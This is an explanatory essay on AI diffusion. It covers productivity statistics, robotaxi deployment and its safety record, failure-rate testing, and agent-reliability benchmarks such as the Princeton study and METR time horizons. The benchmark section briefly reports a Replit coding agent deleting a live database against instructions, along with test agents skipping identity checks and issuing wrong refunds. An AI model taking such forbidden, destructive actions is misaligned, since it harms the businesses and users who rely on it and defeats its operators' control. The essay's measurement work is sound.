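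*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates separately when a technology arrived in a country and how intensively the country uses it. Fink and colleagues do the same, and find that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies. The distinction between arrival and intensity matters for forecasts that rely on S-curves, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. These curves can fit the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that they no longer fit when the measure also includes how much the technology is used. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to the share of firms paying for AI may therefore learn when most firms will have started paying, but not when AI will do most of their work.

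### The productivity J-curve

Economic statistics can make a technology seem to have no effect or cause harm, even when firms are reorganising in earnest to use it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains this with a model of general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use and improve on.

Firms that adopt such a technology also have to invest in training and new processes. These are assets, since they help the firm produce more in later years, but national accounts often miss them. While firms are building these assets, statisticians count the wages of the people who build them but don't count the assets as output, so they underestimate productivity growth. Later, the assets help produce goods and services that statisticians do count, but the assets themselves aren't counted as inputs, so statisticians overestimate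 productivity growth.

Suppose a retailer has 100 staff and produces $10 million of measured output a year. In the second year, ten of them stop serving customers to prepare for an AI agent that will handle refunds. They write down the actual refund policy, train colleagues and redesign how cases pass between the agent and staff. The process they create is worth the $1 million of output they would otherwise have produced. In the third year, all 100 staff serve customers again, and the new process contributes $0.3 million to output.

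| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.3m |
| Value of the new process, which statisticians miss | 0 | $1.0m | 0 |
| Output that comes from the new process | 0 | 0 | $0.3m |
| Measured productivity (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| Corrected productivity (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year and rises by about 14% in the third, a dip and recovery that look like a J on a graph. The correction adds the new process to output in the year staff build it and subtracts its contribution in the year they use it, so corrected productivity doesn't change.

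In the third year of the example, measured productivity overtakes the corrected figure. The American economy had not reached that point with computers by 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the unmeasured assets that go with hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity that year was 15.9% higher than the official figure. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004, so official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between the two dates. They judged the effect of AI at that time to be small but growing.

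A dip doesn't guarantee a recovery, because the retailer's measured productivity in the second year is the same whether or not the refund agent eventually works. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, thought that changes on this scale typically take "decades, rather than years", but warned that firms spend some of that time on technologies and ways of organising that they later abandon.

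### American manufacturers that adopted AI

Some of the early loss from AI is real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data collected with the US Census Bureau on manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. The surveys, which predate ChatGPT, covered any system that learns from data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as one that spots defective products in photographs.

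Plants that used more AI were less productive in the short run. McElheran and colleagues found that a plant one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for many other differences between plants. They also tried to isolate the effect of AI itself by using differences in whether plants had the expertise to adopt it, and estimated a loss of about 44%. They apply this estimate only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on that expertise. Digitally advanced plants that would have adopted AI anyway probably lost much less.

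The retailer in the example lost measured output only because staff were building something useful, but the manufacturers also had trouble with production itself. Half-finished goods piled up, and the plants invested in robots and cut jobs. Older plants accounted for much of the productivity loss, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had previously worked. Losses at individual plants may overstate the productivity loss across a large firm, because plants without AI appeared to become more productive when other plants in the same firm used it.

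Early adopters that survived did better over time. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher on the AI index had about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years in which manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. McElheran and colleagues found evidence of a delay of some years at existing plants, but they can't say how long the dip lasted because they don't know the exact year each plant adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022.

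Much of this AI use was also shallow. In a survey of about 28,500 plants, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% reported any AI use as of 2021. The share was far lower when weighted by intensity of use.

### How far the comparison with electricity holds

David and Wright caution against using electrification to predict the timing of later changes. They found that computers' share of the services from business equipment had grown at almost the same rate as the use of small factory motors did between 1899 and 1914. They thought the match was probably a coincidence, because the spread of computers depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make. Comparing AI with electricity is more useful for identifying which causes of delay they share.

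Factories had to wait for power stations and transmission lines before they could buy cheap electricity, but most customers can reach an AI system through devices and networks they already have. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits a trend to the spread of technologies such as electricity and microwave ovens through American homes. In that trend, the time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. ChatGPT should then have taken about eight years to reach 10% of Americans, but that share were using it weekly in just under two. The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster ChatGPT spread, because people could try it on a free website but had to buy a microwave oven. Epoch AI also notes that a shortage of computing power to run the models could still slow AI's spread.

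Businesses also have less to scrap than the owners of steam-powered factories did. A retailer can add an agent without replacing its old payment software or constructing a new building. But its jobs, rules and routines are designed for people to do the work. If the agent only drafts replies for an otherwise unchanged returns department, the retailer is using it much as the Taftville mill used the motor that turned its old shafts. The retailer would count as an AI adopter but might gain very little.

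Unlike an electric motor, AI may do some of the redesign itself, and Krueger expects very capable AI to do all of it. But the manufacturing results suggest that the redesign takes more than software, because the older plants lost management practices that managers and workers had to keep up every day. Even if AI helped a firm choose better practices, the firm would still have to get people to follow them.

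Discovering what works may be the slowest part of a redesign, but firms can learn it from each other. Britain began building most of its national power grid only in 1929, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to Britain being a follower, able to adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. British manufacturing productivity still grew far more slowly than America's had in the 1920s, and they suggest this was partly because British schools and training suited the new factories less well. Similarly, if one retailer works out how to run customer service around AI agents, its rivals could copy the arrangement much faster than the first retailer developed it, though some would probably gain less from it.

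## From demonstration to service in self-driving cars

Factory owners could buy a working electric motor in the 1880s, so most of the delay that followed came from buyers. Self-driving cars were delayed earlier, during development. They could complete a trip unaided years before they were safe enough to carry the public. They are therefore the longest case study of how long it takes to remove an AI system's rare failures.

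### Waymo's progress from test car to taxi

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and by 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had 11 crashes, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Developers almost always kept a trained operator behind the wheel. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. He told Patel in October 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close.

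The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It began charging for rides near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, at first with employees behind the wheel. In October 2020, about six years after Karpathy's perfect drive, it opened driverless rides to the public there. Early in 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with no driver.

Growth after that was much faster. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted 7.14 million driverless miles by the end of October 2023. The total reached 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles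 Are Piling Up* (2026) found from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026.

By then Waymo's service covered 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo keeps its exact fleet size secret, but Bloomberg has tried to work it out city by city, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

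Even so, robotaxis do almost none of the country's driving. Waymo had passed 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so it drove about 51 million in the following three months. At that pace, its annual mileage would be less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. If its mileage doubled every year, Waymo would need over ten years to reach a tenth of American driving.

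### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. Through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about three of these serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58.

The human figures in this comparison leave out freeways, don't adjust for the time of day and include drunk drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person. But researchers outside Waymo, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large difference, with a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). They counted any crash serious enough to report to the police, many of which injure nobody, so their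 figure can differ from Waymo's without contradicting it.

Serious faults still appeared after years of service. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them crash into chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Later that year, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

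### Missed forecasts, Cruise and Tesla

Ford, General Motors and Tesla all expected to finish much sooner, and all missed their target dates. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors planned to launch robotaxis in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

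Cruise opened a driverless service in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, which is usually the right response to a crash, but she was underneath it and was dragged about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

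Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Within weeks, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, was looking into videos of the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. Musk had told investors that the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that it was still operating only in Austin after that deadline, apart from a Bay Area version with human drivers.

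Jacobs reports that Tesla's robotaxis had nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or 18 per million miles. This rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that most people never would. Waymo is a fairer comparison. Hubbard reports that its cars in California had 6 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, with nobody in the car to prevent them. Nine crashes are too few for a precise rate, and the two fleets drove in different cities a year apart, but Tesla appears to have been well behind Waymo on safety.

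Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, to its Austin service in September 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in two months. That number makes the service look worse than it was, because only four of the cars were driverless, all four were moving at under 5 mph, and nobody was hurt, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. The other four were test cars with a supervising driver. Tesla's robotaxis can also be slow. A Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

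### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% reliability is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, and he thinks each takes about the same work. He told Patel that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

If each nine takes *w* months, cutting the failure rate from *f*₀ to *f*₁ takes *w* × log₁₀(*f*₀/*f*₁) months. Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its developer wants to cut that to about one every 5 million miles, the rate at which human drivers have serious crashes in Waymo's areas. The rate has to fall by a factor of 50,000, or 4.7 nines. At Tesla's pace, that would take 8 to 12 years.

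This would explain why good demonstrations misled so many forecasters. The test car already completes 99% of its miles without a dangerous mistake, so the remaining years of work raise that figure by less than one percentage point. A passenger on a short trip would probably not notice the improvement.

The rule is one engineer's recollection, though, and there is reason to doubt that every nine takes equal work, because rarer failures take longer to find. Waymo took until early 2023 to drive its first million driverless miles, so a fault that occurs once in a million miles would have appeared about once by then. By the third quarter of 2026, Waymo was driving 33.3 million miles a quarter in California, so the same fault would appear there about every three days. A larger fleet can expose rare failures sooner, but a developer can run one only after its cars are fairly safe.

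Waymo expanded from three cities to 14 without a large fall in its injury-crash rate relative to human drivers, so its recent growth doesn't seem to have required another nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in failures). Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.14 million miles, and Waymo reports 82% fewer over 271.3 million miles. The two comparisons differ somewhat in cities and methods, and in nearly half of the recent injury crashes one vehicle hit another from behind, which the one in front often can't prevent. The software may therefore have improved in ways that these rates don't reveal.

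A developer can also launch a less reliable system if it recognises when it is stuck and asks for help. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides. Karpathy suspects that robotaxi companies have only moved the driver out of sight, although he says he doesn't know how Waymo's system works. Based on the California numbers, remote staff seem to do little of the work a driver would. If each stop took five minutes of a staff member's time, staff would spend an average of 12 seconds per ride helping cars, plus any time spent waiting for calls.

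### How much testing proves that failures are rare

A developer also has to show that failures are rare, and the amount of testing this takes grows with every nine. If a car fails with probability *r* on each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *r*, the developer needs a clean run so long that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

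(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*

By this standard, one perfect drive proves very little. If Karpathy's 2014 ride was ten miles long, it ruled out only a car that failed more often than about once every four miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a self-driving car is no more deadly takes about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are less deadly than human drivers takes far more driving. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, and 215 billion if it were 5% lower.

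The same formula gives about 3,000 clean runs for an AI agent that must fail less than once in 1,000 tasks. Any failure during the test makes it longer:

| Failures during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 failure in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 3,000 |
| 1 | 435 million | 4,700 |
| 2 | 578 million | 6,300 |
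| 3 | 711 million | 7,800 |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost match the first figure for deaths, but they don't establish that its death rate is as low as the human rate. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. The miles also come from many versions of its software, and a good record for old versions is only indirect evidence about the current one. If Waymo replaced its software every three months, each version would drive about 51 million miles. Even if nobody died, that would show only that the version's death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

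For this reason, Waymo uses a set of tests and safety arguments, rather than road miles, to decide whether each software release is safe enough to launch. It then uses crash data to check that this process works. Data on more common events also helps. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

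Some safety specialists think the RAND calculation addresses the wrong question. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one researcher points out that developers take many precautions when building a car, so the useful question is how much road testing adds to the confidence they already have. If simulations and design reviews counted for as much as 200 million clean miles, for example, another 75 million would be enough. The criticism is fair, but someone still has to decide how much to count them, and simulations can't include situations that nobody thought of. Another participant argues that averages miss concentrated risks and negligent driving, which affect whether people accept the cars. People might not accept a robotaxi that drove past stopped school buses, for example, even if it was safer overall.

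Testing is much quicker for a refund agent. A retailer with 10,000 requests a week receives 3,000 in about two days, and staff who need a minute to check each decision would spend 50 hours on them. The requests have to be a fair sample of real ones, since running the same 300 requests ten times each would reveal little about unusual cases. To show a failure rate below one in 100,000, the retailer needs 300,000 decisions without a failure, which would take 30 weeks to collect and 5,000 hours to check. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, each model will be replaced before its test is finished.

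### How far the comparison with driving holds

Driving is harder to automate gradually than most office work because a mistake can kill someone before anyone can correct it. An AI agent that handles refunds correctly 90% of the time can save labour if staff check its drafts. A car that is equally reliable saves very little, because a driver must watch the road constantly and may still miss an error. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly on and a person was supposed to be supervising, though the filings don't establish that the software was at fault.

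Robotaxis also need cars, depots and cleaners. Karpathy said Waymo had few cars because the service wasn't yet economical. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger. When Patel pointed out that AI models are much cheaper to copy, Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to deploy than anything physical.

Robotaxi companies also need permission from regulators, while a retailer can switch on a refund agent without asking anyone. Hospitals and banks are closer to the robotaxi companies' position. Waymo needed approval from California's regulator to expand, and after receiving it in August 2026, the company's filings covered 18 counties instead of five. Tesla wants to build a million Cybercabs a year in Germany from 2029, but according to Soha, EU rules currently allow only 1,500 driverless cars of each model to be registered a year.

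Patel gave another reason to expect AI models to spread faster. Developers of self-driving cars spent much of their time teaching the software to recognise objects and handle unfamiliar situations, whereas today's models already have a lot of general knowledge. Taking an AI model into a new industry might then be like taking a robotaxi to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, because language models still make mistakes and have many gaps. Waymo's history partly supports Patel's argument, since the company took 11 years to open its first driverless service to the public and then added most of its 14 cities within about three years.

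Karpathy thinks some software is as unforgiving of errors as driving. A programming error can irreversibly leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. Copies of an AI model also share the same faults, as the recalled Waymo cars did, so the same mistake can happen at thousands of companies at once. The post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* replies that such difficulties delay deployment by years but don't change the eventual outcome, and that even ten years isn't long.

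Much office work mixes tasks where a mistake does little harm with tasks where it could do serious harm, and a firm can separate them. A retailer might let its agent send routine replies after a few thousand runs without an error, because an apology is enough to make up for a bad reply. It would need far more evidence before letting the same agent delete customer records or change a supplier's bank details.

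## Tests of how reliable AI agents are

Before a retailer lets an agent change bank details unattended, it needs to know how often the agent fails, which requests it fails on and how much damage the failures do. Several research groups now test this with simulated customers, web searches and programming tasks. Failures in these tests harm nobody, and researchers can repeat the tests as often as their budgets allow.

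### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton team that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, took their idea of reliability from industries where failures can kill people. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. From the practices of such industries, the team drew four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way.
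- Robustness is whether the agent still works when customers word a request differently, data arrive in a new format or other software fails.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks its rules, and how serious the violations are.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Each attempted GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code, and that people typically answer correctly more than 90% of the time. Each also attempted 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench. The remaining 24 were excluded because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Excluding them made nearly every agent look more predictable, because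 an agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice, but results still varied because of rounding in the computations and the load on the servers. The team then used GPT-4o to reword each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried customer. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and simulated faults such as timeouts in 20% of the agents' calls to other software. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team also used GPT-4o to search the records for broken rules, such as refunds of the wrong amount or skipped identity checks.

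### How the study scores reliability

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. With five runs per task, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 on that task, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies the identical request in two scores 0.04, the lowest possible score for five runs.

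This score can differ between agents with the same success rate. Suppose Agent A always succeeds on eight of ten kinds of request and always fails on the other two, while Agent B succeeds in four of five runs on every kind. Both have an 80% success rate, but Agent A, whose failures staff can anticipate, scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36.

However, a better agent can have a lower consistency score. Suppose an old model always solves 10 of 20 tasks and always fails the rest. Its replacement still solves those 10 every time and solves each of the others in three runs out of five. The success rate rises from 50% to 80%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.52. This may help explain why smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason: larger models have more ways of solving a task, so they vary more from run to run.

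With only five runs per task, luck also affects the score. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on every task would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because by chance it would succeed in all five runs on about a third of the tasks.

Consistency also covers whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent whose cost varies fifty-fold on identical requests is hard to budget for even if it is always right.

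The robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 72% when customers reword their requests, it scores 0.9.

The predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. It rewards calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, for example. An agent that discriminates well reports more confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% on every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but staff can't use its ratings to choose which refunds to check. An equally accurate agent that reported 100% on every correct refund and 0% on every wrong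 one would score 1, and staff could use its ratings to catch every error.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The study reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because it is calculated by multiplying the rate of violations by their average severity and subtracting the result from one. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 10% of tasks gets the same score, 0.975, as one that commits the most serious kind in 2.5% of tasks, although few retailers would consider the two equally safe.

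### What improved and what did not

Success rates rose steadily over two years of model releases, but Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They think this may be because τ-bench gives agents a fixed set of tools and actions, while an agent working on a GAIA question can search the whole web. If it slightly misreads the question, it may spend the rest of the task looking for the wrong thing.

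Calibration and rule-following improved most. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, gave more realistic confidence ratings, although all models were still overconfident on τ-bench.

Discrimination improved much less. On GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and some of the newest models were worse than older ones. On τ-bench, newer models did somewhat better, but for most of the 15 models, sending a person the cases the model was least confident about would have worked about as well as sending cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better. This is a problem for a retailer that wants to use its agent's own confidence ratings to decide which refunds the agent settles and which go to a person.

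Agents handled simulated faults better than reworded requests. Most leading models coped with rewording on τ-bench, but it greatly lowered several models' success rates on GAIA. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found a similar weakness in a small test of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking travel and processing returns. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and corrections.

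Agents in the Princeton study scored close to the maximum when other software failed, but the test may have been too easy. In the published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The first retry has a 30% chance of success, the second 50% and the third 70%. If the code ran that way, all three retries would fail in about 10% of simulated faults, so errors would reach the agent in only about 2% of its calls. Gupta passed errors on to the agents, and success rates fell by 7.5% for one agent design and by 10% for a more elaborate one, in which the model writes a critique of its failed attempt before trying again.

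### Limits of the study

The study covers only two sets of tasks, and each model worked within a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A better scaffold could change the results. The safety scores depend on another AI model's judgement, and choosing what to average is partly subjective. Turning off randomness may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be with settings chosen to maximise success.

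The τ-bench results come from 130 ordinary runs per model. Even 130 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 2.3%, by the rule for failure-free trials used for self-driving cars. Five runs of the same task are also weaker evidence than runs of five different tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have exposed several well-known faults before release. For example, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The argument is plausible, but the researchers already knew about the failures when they matched tests to them. It is harder to tell whether the scores predict failures that haven't happened yet. Firms could help find out by comparing an agent's scores before launch with its record afterwards.

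Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be tested separately even as models become more capable, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two equally accurate models can still differ in how easy their failures are to manage. They accept that a model that never makes a mistake would not need a separate test.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and AI research, and METR times people with relevant expertise on many of them.

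Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. METR runs the agent about eight times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. For example, if the curve gives an agent an 80% chance on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. These times are how long a person takes, and the agent may take far more or less.

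Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

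### From 50% to 99%

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a firm can hand an agent a 12-hour job, since the agent would fail half the time. The firm needs to know how long a job can be before the failure rate becomes unacceptable. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple way to estimate this. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its chance of success then falls by half for every extra stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. That length is the 50% horizon, *h*, so the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

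*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Under this model, a 12-hour task is like four three-hour tasks in a row. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has an 84% chance of completing each one, and a 50% chance of completing all four. Solving for *t* gives the longest task that the agent can complete at a chosen success rate:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

The same formula gives the time it takes for agents to become reliable at a task. If agents complete a task half the time today, they will reach a success rate of *p* on it when the 50% horizon has grown by a factor of 1/log₂(1/*p*). If horizons double every *d* months, that takes *d* × log₂(1/log₂(1/*p*)) months. The table uses a 12-hour horizon and a doubling time of four months, which is within the range of METR's recent estimates.

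| Success rate | Longest task with a 12-hour horizon | Wait until a task that succeeds 50% of the time reaches this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | none |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 3 years |

Beyond 90%, each additional nine of reliability takes a little over 13 months. This resembles Karpathy's march of nines, but at about twice the pace he remembered from Tesla. Reaching 99% would take about 18 months if agents' horizons doubled every 89 days, but more than three years if they doubled every 196 days.

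The formula assumes that the risk of failure stays constant, but it may not. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes would do better on long tasks than the formula predicts. An agent that loses track of what it has done would do worse, because its risk of failure would rise as the task went on.

### Testing the half-life model on Claude Opus 4.5

METR estimated both a 50% and an 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, so its results can be used to test the half-life model. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated the 50% horizon at 289 minutes. From that figure, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was only 27 minutes.

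Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest. If horizons double every four months and later models keep the same ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, a task that succeeds half the time will take about 14 months to reach 80%, rather than the 6.5 months the half-life model predicts. The gap is wider at 99%, where the half-life model puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about four minutes, while a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons, puts it at about seven seconds. Going from 50% to 99% on the same task would take almost four years on that curve, compared with two years under the half-life model.

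One reason for the gap may be that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. An agent that lacks a necessary skill for 20% of ten-minute tasks will succeed on at most 80% of them, even if it never makes a careless mistake. Under the half-life model, splitting a long job into short pieces and checking each one would catch most failures early. That won't help with a piece the agent can't do, though the agent may fail on that piece every time, so the firm can learn to give it to a person. METR's average success rates combine careless mistakes with failures caused by missing skills, so it is useful to also run each task repeatedly, as in the Princeton study, to help tell them apart.

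Faulty tasks could also account for part of the gap. Confusing instructions or scoring errors will make even an excellent agent fail some short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. In its January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, partly because of such problems. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the true value were 110 minutes, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the estimated 27. One model's results aren't enough to determine whether failure risk is constant, but they are a good reason not to calculate a 99% horizon from the formula.

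METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, but not at 99%. Showing a 99% success rate on tasks of even one length would take about 300 runs without a failure, and the tasks would have to be almost free of errors.

### Measuring the newest models

A horizon estimate needs some tasks that the agent can't do, and METR has had trouble finding enough of them. Its January revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take. The new tasks also changed results for models it had already measured. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) reported that by February the larger set was nearly too easy as well.

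Claude Opus 4.6 lacks a robust measurement. Lee notes that its 50% time horizon is estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Under the half-life model, that interval would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon anywhere between 4 and 57 minutes.

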